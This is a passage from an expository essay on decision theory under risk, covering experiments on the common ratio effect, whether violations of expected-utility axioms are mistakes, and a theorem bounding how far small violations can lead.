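Even a stable common ratio preference doesn't show that substitutability is the axiom that fails. Let G be the 0.8 chance of 4,000. Substitutability covers the comparison between a 0.25 chance of 3,000 and a 0.25 chance of G. We also need decomposability to treat the 0.25 chance of G as a 0.2 chance of 4,000.

Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tried to find where the effect arises in an experiment they published in 1998. They placed intermediate problems between the two choices. With Kahneman and Tversky's prizes, the sequence would be:

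1. Choose between a 0.25 chance of 3,000 and a 0.2 chance of 4,000, each settled by a single draw.
2. Choose between two-stage lotteries, each with a 0.25 chance of reaching a second stage. One then gives 3,000 and the other gives G.
3. Decide before the first stage whether to take 3,000 or G if the second stage comes.
4. Reach the second stage, then choose between 3,000 and G.
5. Choose between 3,000 and G with no earlier stage.

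Decomposability requires the same answer to problems 1 and 2. Problems 2 and 3 offer the same options in different words. Follow-through (keeping to the best plan) requires the same answer to problems 3 and 4, and forward-looking choice (ignoring prizes that can no longer occur) requires the same answer to problems 4 and 5. Anyone who answers both problems in each pair the same way also gives the same answer to problems 1 and 5, and so can't show the common ratio effect.

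Cubitt and colleagues gave different people different problems, so that each person made a single choice for real money. They found the break between problems 3 and 4. People were more willing to take the risky option when they had to commit in advance than when they chose after surviving the first stage. This matches the squaring agent that reduces first and then changes its mind. It doesn't match Machina's agent, which lets past risks count, or McClennen's, which keeps to its plan, since both would choose the same before and after the first stage.

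Kahneman and Tversky had obtained a different result with problem 3. When they asked people to decide in advance, 78% took the sure 3,000, almost the same share as in problem 5. Most people seemed to ignore the first stage, as an agent that folds back would. The shift in choices therefore came earlier in the sequence, where only a failure of decomposability or the wording of the problem could explain it. The prizes were hypothetical, which may partly explain the difference in results.

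The review by Blavatskyy and colleagues supports the idea that people's violations of decomposability partly explain the common ratio pattern. The pattern appears about 21 percentage points more often when experimenters present the options as simple probabilities than when they present them as compound lotteries or as frequencies, such as 20 tickets in 100. If people broke only substitutability, presenting a lottery in stages shouldn't make much difference. But frequencies may also make the odds easier to understand, and the review groups them with compound lotteries, so the figure doesn't measure violations of decomposability alone.

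### Whether people miscalculate

A preference can be stable because a person makes the same mistake every time. The earlier finding that people misvalue sure payments much as they misvalue simple lotteries comes from an experiment the economist Ryan Oprea published in 2024. Each sure payment was the average amount in 100 boxes, and people undervalued it when most boxes contained money and overvalued it when few did. A person who misvalued the common ratio gambles in the same way could show the common ratio effect without having any attitude to risk.

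Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues argue in a published comment that many of Oprea's participants misunderstood the task. Most participants made errors on the comprehension questions. Those who made none tended to value the sure payments correctly but still showed the familiar pattern with lotteries. If the comment is right, Oprea's averages mix some participants' confusion with others' real attitudes to risk.

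*The Persistence of Common-Ratio Effects in Multiple-Play Decisions* also tests whether miscalculation explains these failures, by having people consider gambles played many times. If someone plays G 100 times, it pays 3,200 per play on average, and the chance that it pays less in total than 100 sure payments of 3,000 is only about 9%, so there is much less reason to want a guarantee. Common ratio effects became smaller in repeated play but didn't disappear. Neither skill with numbers nor prompts to think about the long run made a significant difference. Weak arithmetic is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although people who are good with numbers may not use that skill.

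Economists don't agree on how to tell whether a choice is a mistake. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods: looking for specific misunderstandings, asking people how confident they are, and checking whether the same pattern appears in a related task that has a correct answer, as Oprea did. The methods identify different choices as mistakes and have conflicting implications for people's real attitudes to risk.

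### Letting people revise their choices

Savage thought about his own answers to Allais's problem and came to treat them as a mistake, so researchers have asked whether other people would do the same. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky gave students the problem, let them read Savage's argument for the axiom and an argument against it, and asked them to choose again. Most of those who had violated the axiom kept their answers.

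Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran an experiment that paid people for their decisions at every stage. They first showed people six rules, including independence, transitivity and dominance, in pictures with coloured circles. People could select rules to be applied to their later choices. For example, if someone selected transitivity and chose A over B and B over C, she would get A when the choice was between A and C. The typical rule was selected by about 85% of people. People then chose between lotteries in ways that could break the rules. Those who had broken a rule they had selected were shown the conflict and could revise either their selection of the rule or their lottery choices.

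Selecting a rule didn't make people more likely to follow it. When they saw a conflict between the rule and their lottery choices, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict in place in just over a third. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the choices that people changed to fit the rule as mistakes by people's own standards.

The experimenters also offered the opposite of each rule, to check that people weren't just accepting every rule they were offered. For example, under the opposite of independence, mixing two lotteries with a third always reverses the preference between them. People selected these opposites only about 10% of the time. But a table in Nielsen and Rehbeck's online appendix shows that 60% of people selected all six rules, and about a third of those contradicted themselves by also selecting the opposite of at least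 one. This suggests that some people selected rules without working out what the rules required.

The 47% also leaves out people who never selected the rule they broke. Nielsen and Rehbeck report that these people broke it about as often as those who had selected it. If we include them using the overall averages, people revised their choices in about 40% of all violations and rejected the rule, either at the start or later, in about 26%. These figures are rough because they combine all six rules, and people may feel differently about independence than about dominance.

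*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) modifies the experiment and finds less support for the rules. It covers dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence, the rule that people break in Allais's problem. Under branch independence, changing a part that two lotteries have in common doesn't change which one a person prefers. The proportion of people who selected each rule ranged from about 40% to more than 80%. About a quarter of participants broke a rule in a way that allowed a clear interpretation, and nearly 70% of those violations were intentional. So we can't take the 85% in the original experiment as a measure of how people regard every rule.

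### Whether endorsement makes an axiom rational

When someone endorses a rule, sees that she has broken it and then changes her choice, we have good reason to think that the first choice didn't express what she wanted. An adviser who held her to the first choice would serve her badly. Her revision is evidence about her own standards, and it supports Savage's view that a person can be wrong about her preferences.

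It is weaker evidence that everyone should follow the rule. Independence sounds reasonable as a general statement, and most of its applications are uncontroversial, so a person can accept it before considering a case where following it means giving up a guarantee. When she meets such a case, she learns something about the rule as well as about her choice, and it isn't obvious which one she should give up. The people who kept their choices in Slovic and Tversky's experiment had considered the case and the argument together.

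People may also revise because they dislike appearing inconsistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck reduced this pressure by letting people change their choices, give up the rule, or do neither, and people changed their choices more than three times as often as they gave up the rule. However, in another online experiment, on independence, people with lower scores on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to revise their choices to fit the axiom. If revision came from careful thought, we might expect the opposite. But the more reflective people may have already considered the matter when they first chose.

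The experiment also tested independence only for one-stage lotteries, so someone who rejected independence might have accepted substitutability for lotteries with visible stages. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that researchers could use the same method to study reduction of compound lotteries.

### How far a small violation can lead

An agent may violate the axioms by so little that expected utility remains a good approximation. Chambers and Echenique prove a theorem that makes this precise. Let u(L) be the chance of the best prize, with the worst prize otherwise, that the agent holds to be exactly as good as lottery L. Suppose we mix L and M, giving L with probability p. An agent that satisfies both axioms gives the mixture the value

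pu(L) + (1−p)u(M).

Chambers and Echenique let the actual value differ from this by less than some number e. They also assume that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, that one sure prize is best and another is worst, and that a larger chance of the best prize instead of the worst is always better. The theorem states that an expected utility function then exists that agrees with u on every sure prize, and that for a lottery with k possible prizes, where k is at least two, it differs from u by less than

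(k − 1) × e.

For e = 0.02 and three prizes, the difference is less than 0.04. In the earlier lottery L = [0.3: a, 0.5: b, 0.2: c], a, b and c have utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0. We can treat L as a 0.3 chance of a and a 0.7 chance of a second lottery over b and c. The second lottery mixes two sure prizes, so its value is within 0.02 of its expected utility. Only 0.7 of that error carries over to L, and mixing in a adds an error of less than 0.02. The total error is therefore below 0.034, within the limit of 0.04.

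The expected utility of L is 0.60, so the agent's value for it lies between 0.56 and 0.64. The other lottery in that example, M = [0.1: a, 0.8: b, 0.1: c], has an expected utility of 0.58, so its value lies between 0.54 and 0.62. These ranges overlap, so the agent may prefer M even though L has the higher expected utility. If the expected utilities of two such lotteries differ by at least 0.08, the agent must rank them as expected utility does.

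Chambers and Echenique call their condition "ε-reduction of compound lotteries", but it combines substitutability with reduction. Their lotteries are probability distributions, so reduction in the ordinary sense holds by definition. The condition replaces L and M with equally good gambles on the best and worst prizes, which requires substitutability, and then multiplies out the probabilities. So e measures how far the two axioms fail together, and we can't tell from it which one is responsible.

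They also prove a version for independence alone, in which equally good lotteries can replace each other after a change of less than e in the probability of the mixture. The guarantee is weaker because the limit is e times the square of the number of prizes. With three prizes and e = 0.02, the limit is 0.18 instead of 0.04.

Chambers and Echenique suggest that realistic violations can be small, using an agent that weights probabilities according to estimates from an earlier experiment. This agent shows the common ratio effect, but it takes the safe option in both choices if we raise the 0.25 chance of 3,000 to 0.27. That change of 0.02 repairs these two choices, but the theorem's condition requires more. By their formula, the agent finds 3,000 as good as about a 93.7% chance of 4,000. A quarter chance of 3,000 should then be as good as a 23.4% chance of 4,000, but the agent finds it only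 as good as a 19.8% chance. So e must be more than 0.036 for this agent, even before we check other lotteries.

The squaring agent that reduces first is further from expected utility. It values a coin toss between a and b the same as an 85.4% chance of a, but the two axioms together require 90%. For other probabilities and prizes the gap is almost 0.1, so the limit for lotteries with three prizes is about 0.2 at best. The guarantee also weakens as the number of prizes grows. With e = 0.02 and 51 prizes, the limit is 1, which is the whole range from the worst prize to the best, so it rules nothing out.

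If an agent with e = 0.02 chose between three-prize lotteries by expected utility instead of by its own ranking, it would lose less than a 0.08 chance of the best prize in any one choice. That loss is small if the best prize is a free lunch, but few patients would ignore it if the best prize were surviving an operation and the worst were dying.
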